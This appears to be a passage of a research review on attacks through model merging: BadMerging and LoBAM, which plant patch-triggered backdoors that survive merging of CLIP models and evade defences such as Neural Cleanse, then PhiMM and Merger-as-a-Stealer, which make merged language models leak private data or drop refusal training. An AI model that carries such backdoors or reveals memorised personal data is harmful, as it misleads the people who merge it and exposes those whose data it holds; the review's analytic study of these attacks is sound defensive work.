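In *BadMerging*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) designed the first backdoor specifically for merging. (A different group wrote *RogueMerge*.) They worked with CLIP, a pre-trained model that matches images with text. Its image encoder and text encoder turn images and phrases into lists of numbers called features. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares the photograph's features with those of every class name, such as "dog" or "stop sign", and picks the closest match. Contributors fine-tune only the image encoder and all keep the same text encoder.

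In the standard experiment, the merging party combines six fine-tuned copies of CLIP. The attacker supplies one, trained on CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of animals and everyday objects) or on ImageNet100, a similar collection. The others classify car models, scenes, satellite images, German traffic signs and pet breeds. The attacker knows nothing about the other tasks, the merging algorithm or the coefficients. The trigger is a small patch that the attacker adds to an image.

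Zhang and colleagues first tested existing attacks on merged models. BadNets worked on every triggered image in the attacker's CIFAR-100 model, but on only 5.0% after merging by task arithmetic with a coefficient of 0.3, and 2.0% after merging by TIES. Dynamic Backdoor, which optimises the patch while training the model, was the best of the older attacks, but its success rate still fell from 100% to between 5% and 28%, depending on the merging method.

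To find out why, the researchers examined the image features at different coefficients. At a coefficient of 1, the features of patched images clustered tightly in the region that CLIP assigns to the attacker's label. As the coefficient fell, each image's features moved steadily away from the cluster, and at zero their position depended on the image's actual content. At the small coefficients that merging parties use, most of the images were outside the target region.

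### A trigger that works at any coefficient

BadMerging tries to keep those features inside the target region all the way from 0 to 1. It does this in two stages.

In the first stage, the attacker designs the patch before planting any backdoor. An optimisation procedure adjusts the pixels until the unmodified base model assigns the attacker's label to almost any image that carries the patch. This covers the case where the coefficient is 0 and the attacker's model contributes nothing. Ideally, the attacker would optimise the patch on a merge of all the other contributors' models, but they don't have those models, so they use the base model instead. The base model is a good substitute because task vectors for different tasks have little in common. Their average cosine similarity was only 0.042, on a scale where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction and 0 means they have no direction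 in common. On a merge of the five other models, the patch worked on 96.4% of CIFAR-100 images.

In the second stage, the attacker fine-tunes the model both to do its normal task and to give the attacker's label to images with the patch. This covers a coefficient of 1. For the values in between, Zhang and colleagues introduced a feature-interpolation loss. At each training step it mixes the features that the two models produce for the same triggered image:

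F = p × features from the attacker's model + (1 − p) × features from the base model

The share p changes at random at each step, and the loss is low only if CLIP would assign the attacker's label to the mixture F. The attacker therefore roughly simulates merges at many coefficients during training, without carrying out any of them.

The toy case helps explain the effect. CLIP's scores for F are the same weighted mixture of its scores for the two sets of features, so the margins against any rival label mix in the same proportions. Suppose the patch gives a difficult image a margin of −1 in the base model and +2 in the attacker's model. Training and testing on the attacker's model alone would both count this as a success. At p = 0.3, however, the mixture has a margin of 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1, and the attack fails. The interpolation loss penalises that failure, so training continues until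 the attacker's model has a margin of, say, +4, which raises the mixture's margin to +0.5. On images where both models have positive margins, every mixture does too, so the attack works whatever the coefficient.

Zhang and colleagues give a slightly different reason for needing this loss: the boundary of the target region is curved, so an intermediate point can fall outside even when both ends are inside. Under their scoring rule, though, the boundaries between labels are flat, so a straight line between two points in the region cannot leave it. The failures probably come from images on which the patch fails at one end and from merged models whose features do not follow a straight line exactly, and a wide margin helps with both.

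The table compares the complete attack with its parts when the attacker contributes the CIFAR-100 model. AdaMerging learns a separate coefficient for each layer from unlabelled data.

| Attack | Attacker's model alone | Task arithmetic | TIES | AdaMerging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| Dynamic Backdoor | 100% | 20.9% | 12.9% | 28.3% |
| Optimised patch, no planted backdoor | 0.5% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 23.2% |
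| Interpolation loss, ordinary patch | 100% | 21.8% | 5.2% | 7.9% |
| BadMerging | 100% | 98.1% | 99.3% | 99.5% |

The patch is less successful in the third row than on the five other models, where it achieved 96.4%, because this merge also includes a normally trained CIFAR-100 model that resists the patch almost completely. Even at a coefficient of 0.3, that model evidently passes on much of its resistance. In the complete attack, the attacker's model therefore adds the backdoor and also replaces a normal model that would have protected the merge. Part of BadMerging's success comes from a weakness that the base model already had.

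The victim would see no loss of quality. Under task arithmetic, the merged model's average accuracy over the six tasks was 76.5% when it included a clean CIFAR-100 model and 76.4% when it included the backdoored one. The base model without fine-tuning scored 59.1%.

The attack was also robust to changes in the merge. Its ASR fell from 100% with two models to 92.5% with eight. It stayed above 90% when all contributors trained on the same task and the merging party averaged their models, a setting in which the ASR of older attacks dropped to zero as the number of models grew. The attacker had little need for the other contributors' task vectors, since having them raised the ASR only from 98.1% to 100%. With ViT-L/14, the largest image encoder tested, the attack worked on 94.5% of images under task arithmetic.

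### Attacks on another contributor's task

In the tests described so far, the merged model misclassified images from the task the attacker had trained on. Zhang and colleagues also tested off-task attacks, which target other contributors' tasks. For example, someone who supplies a model for recognising animals and household objects could make the merged model read a speed limit sign as a stop sign.

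This works because every contributor uses the same text encoder. The attacker can compute the features of the words "stop sign" without seeing the traffic-sign data, then train a model to match triggered images to those features. The attacker must choose the target label in advance and have a few pictures of it (five in the experiments), but does not know the task's other labels.

The attacker needed two additions to design a patch with so little information. The first replaces the unknown labels with several hundred random class names, such as "apple" or "office". If a patch makes an image look more like a stop sign than like any of these, it will probably do the same against the real alternatives. The attack lowered the merged model's accuracy by an average of 3.4 percentage points without the random names, and by a negligible amount with them.

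The other addition alters the five pictures. CLIP already recognises them as the target, so they can't be used unaltered to train a patch that changes an image's label to the target. The attacker crops them and changes their pixels imperceptibly until the base model misclassifies them, then optimises the patch to restore the correct label. The altered pictures still resemble the other images in the target task, so the patch works better on those images than one designed on CIFAR-100 images.

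When the target was the car model "Acura RL", the attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 89.2% to 96.3% across five merging methods, while no older attack exceeded 2.5%. For "stop sign", it ranged from 92.9% to 99.1%. Car models and traffic signs were the hardest targets because their labels are so similar to one another. The attack was somewhat less effective on the larger ViT-L/14 encoder, where the ASR for the car label was between 79.0% and 88.4%. One contributed model could also carry many backdoors. With 15 targets from several tasks, the average ASR was 96.5%.

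*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) points out that defenders can look for a visible patch. Zhang and colleagues also tried an almost invisible pattern over the image. It succeeded on 94.5% of CIFAR-100 images under task arithmetic, compared with 13.5% for the best older invisible trigger.

General-purpose defences did not stop BadMerging. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct a trigger for each label and flags any label whose trigger is unusually small, classified every backdoored model as clean. Another defence deletes neurons that contribute little to normal answers. By the time it had reduced the merged model's accuracy on the target task to below 50%, the ASR had fallen by only about 11 percentage points for CIFAR-100 and less than one for ImageNet100. Researchers designed these tools for single models, and defences specific to merging came later.

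### Compensating for a weak LoRA backdoor

BadMerging assumes that the attacker can run full fine-tuning. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *LoBAM* that the attack is much weaker when the attacker trains with LoRA instead. In a six-model merge of ViT-L/14 encoders under task arithmetic, the attack success rate on the attacker's own task fell from 98.6% with full fine-tuning to 57.3% with a rank-8 adapter, and on another contributor's task from 98.3% to 35.3%.

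The researchers suspected that LoRA changes the weights too little. The distance from the base model, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights, was 129 for the fully fine-tuned attack model and only 5.3 for the rank-8 LoRA model. Smaller changes can lose less of their effect before the trigger stops working. But distance cannot be the whole explanation, because doubling the rank to 16 increased the distance by half, to 8.0, and raised the attack success rate by little more than one percentage point.

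LoBAM makes the planted change larger after training. The attacker fine-tunes two copies of the base model with LoRA on the same task, one normally and one with the BadMerging backdoor. The uploaded model is

uploaded model = benign model + k × (malicious model − benign model)

with k greater than 1. Both copies have learned the task, so subtracting one from the other should remove most of what they share and leave mainly the backdoor. If a weight is 0.80 in both models, it stays at 0.80 whatever the factor. If it is 1.20 in the benign model and 1.25 in the malicious one, a factor of 4 changes it to 1.40. Yin and colleagues base this on an earlier finding from *LoRA-as-an-Attack!*, that a malicious fine-tune keeps its backdoor mostly in certain layers and its normal skills in others.

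In the toy case, suppose a LoRA backdoor adds only 2.5 to the margin of −2. It works in the attacker's model, where the margin is +0.5, but after merging with a coefficient of 0.3 the margin is −1.25. If the attacker quadruples the shift to 10, the merged model has a margin of +1 and the backdoor fires.

The table compares LoBAM with BadMerging when both use rank-8 adapters. The attacker's own task is CIFAR-100, and the other contributor's task is recognising scenes.

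| Attack and target | Simple averaging | Task arithmetic | TIES | AdaMerging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadMerging, own task | 53.8% | 57.3% | 47.0% | 36.0% |
| LoBAM, own task | 98.7% | 99.4% | 98.1% | 74.5% |
| BadMerging, other task | 34.8% | 35.3% | 45.1% | 35.6% |
| LoBAM, other task | 97.5% | 99.0% | 99.7% | 71.4% |

Two other combinations of datasets gave similar results. With eight models in the merge, the attack success rate (ASR) under task arithmetic was still at least 92%. AdaMerging offered some protection when the other contributors had fully fine-tuned their models. When they had used LoRA, as the attacker did, LoBAM succeeded at least 98% of the time under all four merging methods.

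Under task arithmetic, the ASR levelled off at an enlargement factor of about 3.5 for the attacker's own task and 4.5 for the other task. When Yin and colleagues instead multiplied all the malicious model's weights by a single factor, the ASR dropped from 57.3% to almost zero at a factor of 3. They take this as evidence that the attacker must enlarge the backdoor selectively. The comparison is weak, because multiplying every weight also multiplies the base model's weights and is likely to break the network. Enlarging only the malicious model's task vector would have been a fairer comparison.

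Enlargement can also expose the attacker. With a factor of 6, the uploaded model was at a distance of 57 from the base, close to the 62 of an ordinary fully fine-tuned model, but a factor of 10 raised the distance to 102, so the attacker has to limit the factor. The comparison with full fine-tuning also favours the attacker. If everyone else uses LoRA and their models are between about 4 and 9 from the base, as the LoRA models were before enlargement, a model at 57 would be easy to spot. The tests with LoRA contributors measured only the attack success rate, not how easily the upload could be detected.

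Yin and colleagues argue that starting from the benign model should preserve its normal performance, but they report no accuracy for either the uploaded or the merged model. Accuracy matters because the merging party might reject a model that had become much worse at its advertised task. The evidence that LoBAM preserves normal performance is weaker than the evidence for BadMerging, which has detailed accuracy figures for every task.

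### What the image experiments leave open for language models

The main experiments for both attacks used image classifiers. Later researchers adopted the attacks as standard tests for defences. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026), for instance, uses BadMerging to represent attackers with the resources for full fine-tuning and LoBAM to represent those limited to LoRA. High success rates in such tests are still weak evidence of how well the attacks would work on a model that writes text.

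Parts of BadMerging depend on features of CLIP that a chatbot lacks. An attacker can change the pixels of a patch by tiny amounts and measure the effect of each change, whereas a text trigger consists of whole words or tokens. Finding a phrase that makes an unmodified language model give a particular answer to any question is also much harder than finding a patch that makes CLIP choose one of 100 labels. The interpolation loss compares a single set of features with a fixed list of class names. In a language model's answer, each word affects the next, so a backdoor that makes the right first word likely may still fail to produce the intended sentence. The attack on other contributors' tasks also relies on a text encoder that nobody changes, and merged language models normally have no such fixed part.

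Zhang and colleagues expected their two-stage attack to work for text generation too. They sketched a version in which the attacker first finds a trigger that makes the base model give a chosen response and then trains the backdoor with that trigger, but they left the experiments to future work. LoBAM's formula is easier to transfer because it applies to the weights of any network, and other researchers later tested it on text generators. But enlarging the difference between two fine-tunes could make a language model less fluent while strengthening its backdoor, and attack success rates on image models don't measure fluency.

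*Backdoor Vectors* (2025) combines several planted changes into one stronger backdoor, again for CLIP-like models, and lists large language models as an area still to explore. In 2024, the direct evidence on language models came from Arora and colleagues, whose backdoors mostly disappeared in the merge. Those backdoors were not designed to survive merging, so the result does not show how a language-model backdoor designed for it would perform.

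## A merged-in model that teaches the victim's model to reveal its data, 2025

In February 2025, Guo and colleagues published PhiMM (Phishing Model Merging), which was, as far as they knew, the first attack that uses model merging to extract another contributor's private data. The attacker publishes a model trained to answer requests for personal data it has memorised. If somebody merges it with a victim's model fine-tuned on private records, the merged model also answers requests for personal data in those records. The attacker never sees the weights of the victim's model.

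### How the phishing model learns to answer

The attacker fine-tunes a copy of the base model on auxiliary data, a collection of private texts like those the victim might hold, so that the model memorises many of them. The attacker then turns the same texts into exercises. For data extraction, each exercise consists of a text with the personal details blanked out, a request for those details, and the true details as the answer. Because of the earlier memorisation, the model can learn to answer by recalling the texts as well as by guessing from context.

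Suppose the attacker's data includes a letter about a parcel for a Ms Okafor, and the victim's data includes a letter about a loan to a Mr Lindqvist. The phishing model learns to fill in "Okafor" when given the first letter with the name missing. After the merge, the attacker sends the second letter with its name missing, and the merged model may fill in "Lindqvist", which only the victim's model had learned.

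Guo and colleagues attribute this to the general finding that merged models inherit their parents' skills, but do not examine what happens inside the network. One plausible reason is that two models fine-tuned from the same base store memorised text in similar ways, so learning to retrieve one set of texts also helps retrieve another. *The Janus Interface* had reported a similar effect in a single model, where training on a few known pairs of names and addresses restored the model's recall of many others.

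The researchers also train the model to recall the whole text and write it out with the blanks filled in before listing the missing details. This raised the average attack success rate (ASR) from 13.4% to 14.9%.

A model that only fills in blanks would attract few users, so the attacker adds a useful skill as cover, such as mathematics, medicine or programming. Training on the new skill alone could make the model forget the phishing habit. The attacker therefore trains on both together and minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

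L = α × L(phishing) + (1 − α) × L(cover)

L(phishing) is the model's average loss on the correct answers to the phishing requests, and L(cover) is its average loss on the texts that teach the cover skill. A larger α preserves more of the phishing behaviour but weakens the cover skill. Varying α had little effect on extraction in the test, where the ASR stayed between roughly 26% and 28%, even when α was 0 and training no longer included the phishing loss.

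### What the attacker needs

Besides text-only access to the victim's website, the attacker must already have the text around any detail they want to extract. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2025), an overlapping team, consider this realistic in *R.R.* because developers sometimes release datasets with the personal details removed.

The attacker also has to find the right website. Hugging Face's model pages sometimes list the parents of a merged model, but a commercial service need not disclose them. Guo and colleagues therefore train the phishing model to begin each recalled passage with an unusual marker. On the Enron emails, the merged Llama model produced the marker 14,186 times, compared with 128 for the victim's model before the merge. The marker is less distinctive in other cases. The victim's Phi model already produced it 4,642 times before the merge, so an attacker would have to compare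 how often it appears over many requests.

The auxiliary data is the hardest requirement to meet. Guo and colleagues list the need for it as a limitation, suggest that such data might come from a leak, and propose trying artificial data in future. Their extraction experiments divided each dataset evenly between attacker and victim. With Enron, each side had about 16,000 emails from the same company.

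This split gives the attacker much more than a general idea of the victim's records. The attacker's half probably mentions many of the same employees, offices and projects. Email collections also contain replies and forwarded messages, and the paper describes filtering texts by length and by the personal details in them but does not mention removing near-copies, so parts of one conversation may be in both halves. The halves also share a style and the same kinds of blanks, even where they have no facts in common, which should make the phishing behavior easier to transfer. A stranger who uploads a mathematics model to a public hub would rarely have half of a future victim's archive. The split is more realistic for a former employee, or for a competitor with similar records. Testing a phishing model trained on one dataset against a victim trained on another would show how much the attack depends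 on this similarity, but Guo and colleagues did not do this.

### How much more the merged model reveals

The experiments used four models with 2 to 4 billion weights each. Besides Enron, the extraction tests used judgments of the European Court of Human Rights (ECHR) and AI4Privacy, a collection of short texts with labelled personal details. The researchers merged the victim's model and the phishing model with a coefficient of 0.5 each. The results varied with the merging algorithm and improved with model size.

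They compared the phishing request with two older attacks. The prefix attack gives the model the words before the missing detail and lets it continue. The prompt attack shows the model the text with blanks and asks it to fill them in, without any special training. The table gives the best result of any attack on the victim's model before the merge, then the results for the phishing request.

| Private data | Model | Best attack before merging | Phishing request before merging | Phishing request after merging | Gain over best earlier attack, in points |
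|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | Llama-3.2-3B | 17.4% | 3.3% | 27.4% | 10.0 |
| Enron | Gemma-2-2B | 20.3% | 1.8% | 32.0% | 11.7 |
| Enron | Phi-3.5-mini | 11.0% | 3.4% | 20.3% | 9.3 |
| Enron | Qwen-2.5-3B | 12.2% | 2.3% | 23.4% | 11.2 |
| ECHR | Llama-3.2-3B | 10.6% | 2.1% | 14.9% | 4.3 |
| ECHR | Gemma-2-2B | 15.3% | 1.3% | 17.1% | 1.8 |
| ECHR | Phi-3.5-mini | 8.6% | 1.7% | 11.3% | 2.7 |
| ECHR | Qwen-2.5-3B | 7.4% | 1.4% | 11.6% | 4.2 |
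| AI4Privacy | Llama-3.2-3B | 3.1% | 3.1% | 5.0% | 1.9 |
| AI4Privacy | Gemma-2-2B | 7.5% | 2.1% | 7.6% | 0.1 |
| AI4Privacy | Phi-3.5-mini | 4.1% | 3.5% | 4.7% | 0.6 |
| AI4Privacy | Qwen-2.5-3B | 4.1% | 1.7% | 4.7% | 0.6 |

On Enron with Llama, the phishing request's recovery rate rose from 3.3% to 27.4%, an eightfold increase. But much of this information was available before the merge, since the prefix attack had already recovered 17.4% from the victim's model. The starting figure is low partly because the researchers counted a phishing answer only if the correct detail followed a set keyword, and a model without the phishing training often doesn't use the requested layout.

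Averaged over all 12 cases, the phishing request gained 12.7 percentage points over its own result before the merge, but only 4.9 over the best earlier attack. The average gain over the best earlier attack was 10.6 points for Enron, 3.3 for ECHR and 0.8 for AI4Privacy. In their abstract, Guo and colleagues report a 3.9% increase in leaked personal data. That figure doesn't exactly match the table, but it is much closer to the 4.9-point gain than to the 12.7-point gain.

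The comparison with the best earlier attack measures the added risk to the victim, but an attacker who can reach only the merged model has to choose among attacks on that model. Merging cut the success of the prefix attack on Llama's ECHR model from 10.6% to 6.1% and weakened it in all the other cases too. On Enron, the prefix attack averaged 9.3% after merging, compared with 25.8% for the phishing request. A victim who tested the merged model only with older attacks might conclude that merging had made it safer.

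One control shows that merging alone does not cause the increase. When the researchers merged the victim's Llama model with an ordinary specialist model, the phishing request recovered an average of 2.7% across the three datasets, about the same as before the merge (2.8%). After a merge with the phishing model, it recovered 15.8%.

The older attacks in the comparison were also not the strongest available. Meng and colleagues point out that a prefix attack cannot use text after the blank. For example, a delivery address that follows the name of a parcel's recipient could help identify the recipient, but the prefix ends before the address. The phishing request includes the text on both sides of the blank. The scoring favoured the older attacks in one respect, because Guo and colleagues accepted a correct detail anywhere in the attacks' output.

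Without any merging, Meng and colleagues ask the victim's model to write out the whole text several times with the blanks filled in, collect the candidates, and give each one a score:

score = L / (L_base + b) − 1

L is the loss of the victim's model on the text from the candidate onwards, L_base is the base model's loss on the same text, and b is a constant that limits how strongly the base model affects the ranking. The method chooses the candidate with the lowest score. It recovered 20.6% of the details from a Llama-3.2-3B model trained on Enron and 14.8% from one trained on ECHR, compared with 9.1% and 7.2% for the prefix attack in the same tests.

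These percentages are not directly comparable with the PhiMM results, because the tests differed and the prefix attack succeeded much more often in PhiMM's tests. Still, the ranking method at least doubled the prefix attack's success rate, whereas PhiMM raised the best earlier rate by a little over half on Enron with Llama. An attacker who could read word probabilities might therefore have gained as much from ranking on the unmerged model as from PhiMM. Ranking needs those probabilities, and the website in PhiMM's scenario does not show them, so PhiMM matters most for an attacker who sees only text.

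### Recall and guesswork

A correct answer does not prove that the merged model memorized it from the victim's data. One success that Guo and colleagues show comes from an ECHR judgment about the capture of Alkhan-Kala, a village in Chechnya. The merged model correctly filled in the date of a news broadcast and the nationality of the forces, "Russian". The date is hard to guess from the sentence, but anyone who knew about the war could have guessed "Russian".

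Success also depended on the type of detail. Locations were the easiest to recover from Enron and ECHR, and gender was the easiest in AI4Privacy. Guo and colleagues explain that these answers are short and have few possible values, which also makes them easy to guess. The overall rate combines phone numbers with cities and dates, so a rate of 27.4% does not mean that an attacker would recover 27.4% of the victim's phone numbers.

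Guessing could account for a large part of the AI4Privacy result. The researchers list 12 types of detail for that dataset, one of which is a person's sex. If all 12 were equally common and the model chose between two sexes at random, it would fill in 1 in 24 blanks correctly, or 4.2%, without having memorized any of the data. The measured rates after merging were 4.7% to 7.6%. The true mix of types may be quite different, which would change the 4.2% estimate.

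On Enron, guesses could also draw on the attacker's half of the emails. If the same manager appears in both halves, the phishing model may supply the name without any help from the victim's weights. A suitable control would send the same requests to the phishing model merged with the plain base model, and subtract:

leak from the victim = success with the victim's model − success with the base model

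Guo and colleagues report the first term but not the second. Merging with an ordinary specialist does not supply the second, because that model never learned to answer the request, so its results are little evidence of how well a trained guesser would do. The large gain on Enron and the tiny one on AI4Privacy could mean that shared names and places helped. A simpler explanation that also fits is that the victim's models memorised less of AI4Privacy, where the older attacks did badly too.

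Another way to limit guessing is to exclude questions that give away their answers. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measured how much of each target already appears in the prompt:

overlap = length of the longest string shared by prompt and target / length of the target

If a prompt contains a fax number that matches the target phone number in the first seven of eight digits, the overlap is 7/8, or about 0.88. For the largest model Luo and colleagues tested, the average overlap was 0.85 for phone numbers it recovered and 0.18 for those it missed. For email addresses, the averages were 0.90 and 0.50. When they excluded prompts with a high overlap, recovery fell to nearly zero in all 32 languages.

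That result does not carry over directly to PhiMM. Luo and colleagues studied models pre-trained on a huge web collection, and even before the correction the largest model recovered only about 1% of email addresses. The victims' models in PhiMM were trained repeatedly on a small collection and probably memorised more of it. The overlap measure would also miss many of PhiMM's easy guesses, since a guessable word such as "Russian" need not appear in the prompt. A merge with the base model would catch easy guesses whether or not they overlap with the prompt.

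### Asking whether a text was in the training data

For membership inference, the attacker trains a separate phishing model. Each of its exercises pairs a complete text with the question of whether that text was in the training data, so the attacker must have the full text of anything they want to test. Guo and colleagues used news articles from XSum and AG News and Wikipedia passages from WikiText. The victim trained on 20,000 texts from one of these collections, and the attacker had another 10,000 texts labelled as training data and 10,000 labelled as unseen.

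This test is less vulnerable to the guessing problem. The researchers drew the victim's training texts and the unseen texts at random from the same collection, so subject or style should not reveal which is which. If the merged model retained nothing of the victim's data, the AUC should be about 0.5.

The next table shows the AUC averaged over the three collections. The two older tests, the reference-model and neighbourhood tests, both use the model's word probabilities.

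| Model | Phishing request before merging | Phishing request after merging | Reference-model test before merging | Neighbourhood test before merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

With Llama and Gemma, an attacker who reads only text did almost as well as one with access to probabilities. On WikiText, the merged Llama model reached 0.80, above the 0.78 of the reference-model test on the same model. The attack was much weaker with Phi and Qwen. On average, the phishing request gained 17.3 points on a scale of 100 over its own starting point, which was at the level of guessing. This gain is close to the 17.4% in the abstract by Guo and colleagues. However, the phishing request scored on average 8.6 points lower than the reference-model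 test did before merging. The abstract's two main figures therefore seem to use different baselines.

Some of the figures from before merging are unreliable because so few answers could be scored. An answer had to contain one of two expected words, and the victim's Qwen model gave neither in 3,980 of about 4,000 answers on XSum and 3,951 on AG News. Its AUC of 0.60 on AG News is therefore based on a few dozen answers, and the apparent drop to 0.56 after merging is probably noise.

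A yes-or-no answer is also less useful than a probability. When a test gives only two possible answers, its AUC is

AUC = ½ + ½ × (share of training texts flagged − share of other texts flagged)

An AUC of about 0.75 could mean that the model flags 70% of training texts and 20% of others. If an attacker checked 1,000 texts of which 10 were in the training data, the model would correctly flag 7 and wrongly flag 198. An attacker who gets only a yes or no for each text can't raise the threshold to keep only the most certain cases, as they could with probabilities.

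Recalling before answering made more difference here than for extraction. Before giving its final answer, the model repeated the text and stated whether it had been in the training data. This raised the average AUC from 0.60 to 0.66, but with Qwen it lowered the AUC on two of the three collections. For those two cases, and for two with Gemma, the main results come from a phishing model trained without this step, so they show the better of two versions.

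### Whether the cover works, and what happens in larger merges

With Llama, adding the cover skill only reduced the extraction attack's average success rate over the three datasets from 15.8% to 15.4%. The merged model scored 48.3% on medical questions, compared with 49.0% after a merge with an honest medical model and 2.5% for the victim's model alone. For mathematics, the corresponding scores were 44.8%, 50.3% and 4.1%.

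Some of the individual results behind these averages are low enough that a careful user would notice. When the victim's data was ECHR, the merged Llama model scored 33.2% in mathematics, compared with 52.6% after a merge with an honest mathematics model. Guo and colleagues conclude that users would find the phishing model hard to tell from a real specialist, but they report skill scores for merged models, while a user choosing a model on a hub would look first at the scores of the uploaded model itself.

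The cover skill weakened the membership attack more than the extraction attack. Llama's average AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.68. On XSum, it was 0.72 with mathematics as the cover and 0.63 with medicine. The researchers take the larger drop as a sign that the model forgets the membership behavior more easily than the extraction behavior.

The version that Guo and colleagues published in July 2025 keeps the main results of the February preprint and adds a test with more than two models. They merged the victim's model and the phishing model with one, two or three harmless specialist models. The figures for two models match the Enron figures in the main results.

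| Models in the merge | Llama | Gemma | Phi | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's and phishing model | 27.4% | 32.0% | 20.3% | 23.4% |
| With a mathematics model | 16.5% | 22.2% | 12.7% | 14.9% |
| With mathematics and code models | 11.4% | 15.1% | 9.5% | 10.8% |
| With mathematics, code and medical models | 8.7% | 9.8% | 7.8% | 8.0% |

Guo and colleagues attribute the decline to the shrinking share of the attacker's task vector. If the merging party gives every model an equal share, the victim's share shrinks too, so the merged model may follow the request less reliably and retain less of the private data. With two harmless models added, the phishing request recovered less from every merged model than the prefix attack had recovered from the victim's model alone.

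## A merged-in model that removes the refusal to give personal data, 2025

Guo and colleagues attacked models that had not been trained to keep private data secret. A careful company would train its model to refuse when a user asks for a customer's email address. Lu and colleagues, of Huazhong University of Science and Technology, presented an attack on models with this training at a conference in November 2025. In Merger-as-a-Stealer, the attacker contributes a model trained only to begin its answers to such requests with agreement. After the merge, the refusals mostly disappear, and the merged model gives out addresses that the victim's model had memorised.

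### What the victim and the attacker each do

The victim first fine-tunes a public model on records that contain personal data, which the model memorises, and then trains it to refuse requests for that data. Lu and colleagues tried two common methods for the refusal training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same question and makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses single answers, each marked as good or bad. In both cases the good answer was a refusal and the bad answer contained the real address.

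Refusal training comes last in this scenario because later fine-tuning, even on harmless data, can weaken the model's refusals. But a merge also changes the weights after refusal training, and the victim does not control that change.

The attacker is one of several contributors who give their models to a trusted organisation for merging. They must know which base model the others used and the name of a person they know to be in the victim's data. They never see the victim's data or weights and have only black-box access to the merged model. They start with much less information than PhiMM's attacker, who also needed the text around the missing detail.

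To build the malicious model, the attacker writes questions about people's personal details. Each question comes with an answer that agrees to help and stops just before the detail. These examples contain names but no other personal data. If each term below stands for the change in weights that one kind of training produced, the merge is

merged model = base model + λ₁ × (memorised data + refusal) + λ₂ × agreement

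In the main experiments, λ₁ was 0.8 and λ₂ was 0.2. Memorisation and refusal both weaken slightly, but the attacker's vector counteracts only the refusal.

### Why a compliant opening is enough

Each new word of an answer depends on the words before it, so the chance that a model reveals an address is roughly

P(address) = P(compliant opening) × P(address | compliant opening)

Suppose both factors are 0.9 after the model memorises the address, so it answers correctly 81% of the time. Refusal training could lower the second factor, which would amount to forgetting the address. Or it could lower only the first, say to 0.001, and the model would then reveal the address less than once in a thousand attempts. A test made up only of direct questions can't distinguish these outcomes. If a merge then restores the first factor to 0.9 and dilution reduces the second to 0.7, the model gives the address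 63% of the time.

There is good evidence that refusal training mostly changes the opening of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) calls this "shallow safety alignment" and links several known attacks to it. In a prefilling attack, for example, the attacker writes the first few words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) cites a finding that the first word of refusal typically comes within the first 20 tokens of an answer. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) describes the safety training of present-day models in the same terms and proposes a method that spreads its effect over more of the answer.

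A chatbot website normally doesn't let users write the beginning of the model's answer. Merger-as-a-Stealer gets around this by building the compliant opening into the weights.

Researchers had already seen memorised text reappear when a chatbot stopped behaving like one. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr and colleagues explain that their divergence attack makes the model fall back on continuing text. According to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), ChatGPT at first appeared to have memorised about 50 times less than other models, but $200 worth of queries showed that this was wrong. *Retracing the Past* (2025) prepares aligned models for extraction by fine-tuning them on deliberately mismatched questions and answers. That attack requires fine-tuning the target model, whereas a contributor to a merge can weaken the refusals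 without having the victim's weights.

### How much the merged models revealed

The main experiments covered five models with 7 to 14 billion weights each. For each experiment, Lu and colleagues chose 200 pairs of names and email addresses, either from the set of 3,333 people in the Enron emails or from LeakPII, a collection of 1,000 invented people that they created. They merged the victim's model with the attacker's and scored the answers by exact match.

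Before merging, three of the five models revealed nothing. Gemma revealed at most 1% of the addresses and Mistral at most 3.5%. The next table gives the rates after merging, with the SLERP result first in each cell and the task arithmetic result second.

| Victim's model | Enron, refusal by DPO | Enron, refusal by KTO | Invented people, refusal by DPO | Invented people, refusal by KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
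| Llama-2-13B | 76.0% / 75.5% | 70.0% / 69.0% | 17.5% / 20.5% | 27.0% / 39.5% |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 76.0% / 76.0% | 65.0% / 46.0% | 35.0% / 36.5% | 67.0% / 58.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | 76.0% / 76.0% | 41.5% / 41.5% | 59.0% / 32.5% | 34.0% / 30.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 76.0% / 75.5% | 54.0% / 54.0% | 12.5% / 12.5% | 32.0% / 44.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 76.0% / 76.0% | 70.0% / 70.0% | 88.5% / 88.5% | 68.0% / 68.0% |

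The attack worked in all 40 cases, although the rates ranged from 12.5% to 88.5%. KTO held up better than DPO on the Enron data, but neither method was consistently better on the invented people. Lu and colleagues appear to be mistaken in writing that a KTO result on the public data surpassed 88%, because their only figures that high are for Mistral with DPO on the invented people.

SLERP and task arithmetic usually gave similar results, as expected when the two models are close to the same base. The exceptions are hard to explain. The rate for Qwen with KTO on Enron was 65% under one method and 46% under the other, and the gap for DeepSeek with DPO on the invented people was larger. Lu and colleagues give a single figure for each case, so the results don't show how much the rates would vary with retraining.

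### Evidence that the data was still in the weights

The invented people's email addresses are stronger evidence of memorisation than PhiMM's results. Each address combines a name with a random number, usually of four to six digits. Even someone who knew the rest of the address would have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing a three-digit number, and far less chance of guessing a longer one. The attacker's examples did not contain the numbers either, so the merged model must have taken them from the victim's weights. The Enron addresses are weaker evidence because they often follow from a person's name, so the merged model could have guessed some of them. The base models may also have seen the Enron emails during pre-training.

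Lu and colleagues also extracted other kinds of detail about the invented people.

| Detail | Llama-2-13B | Qwen1.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
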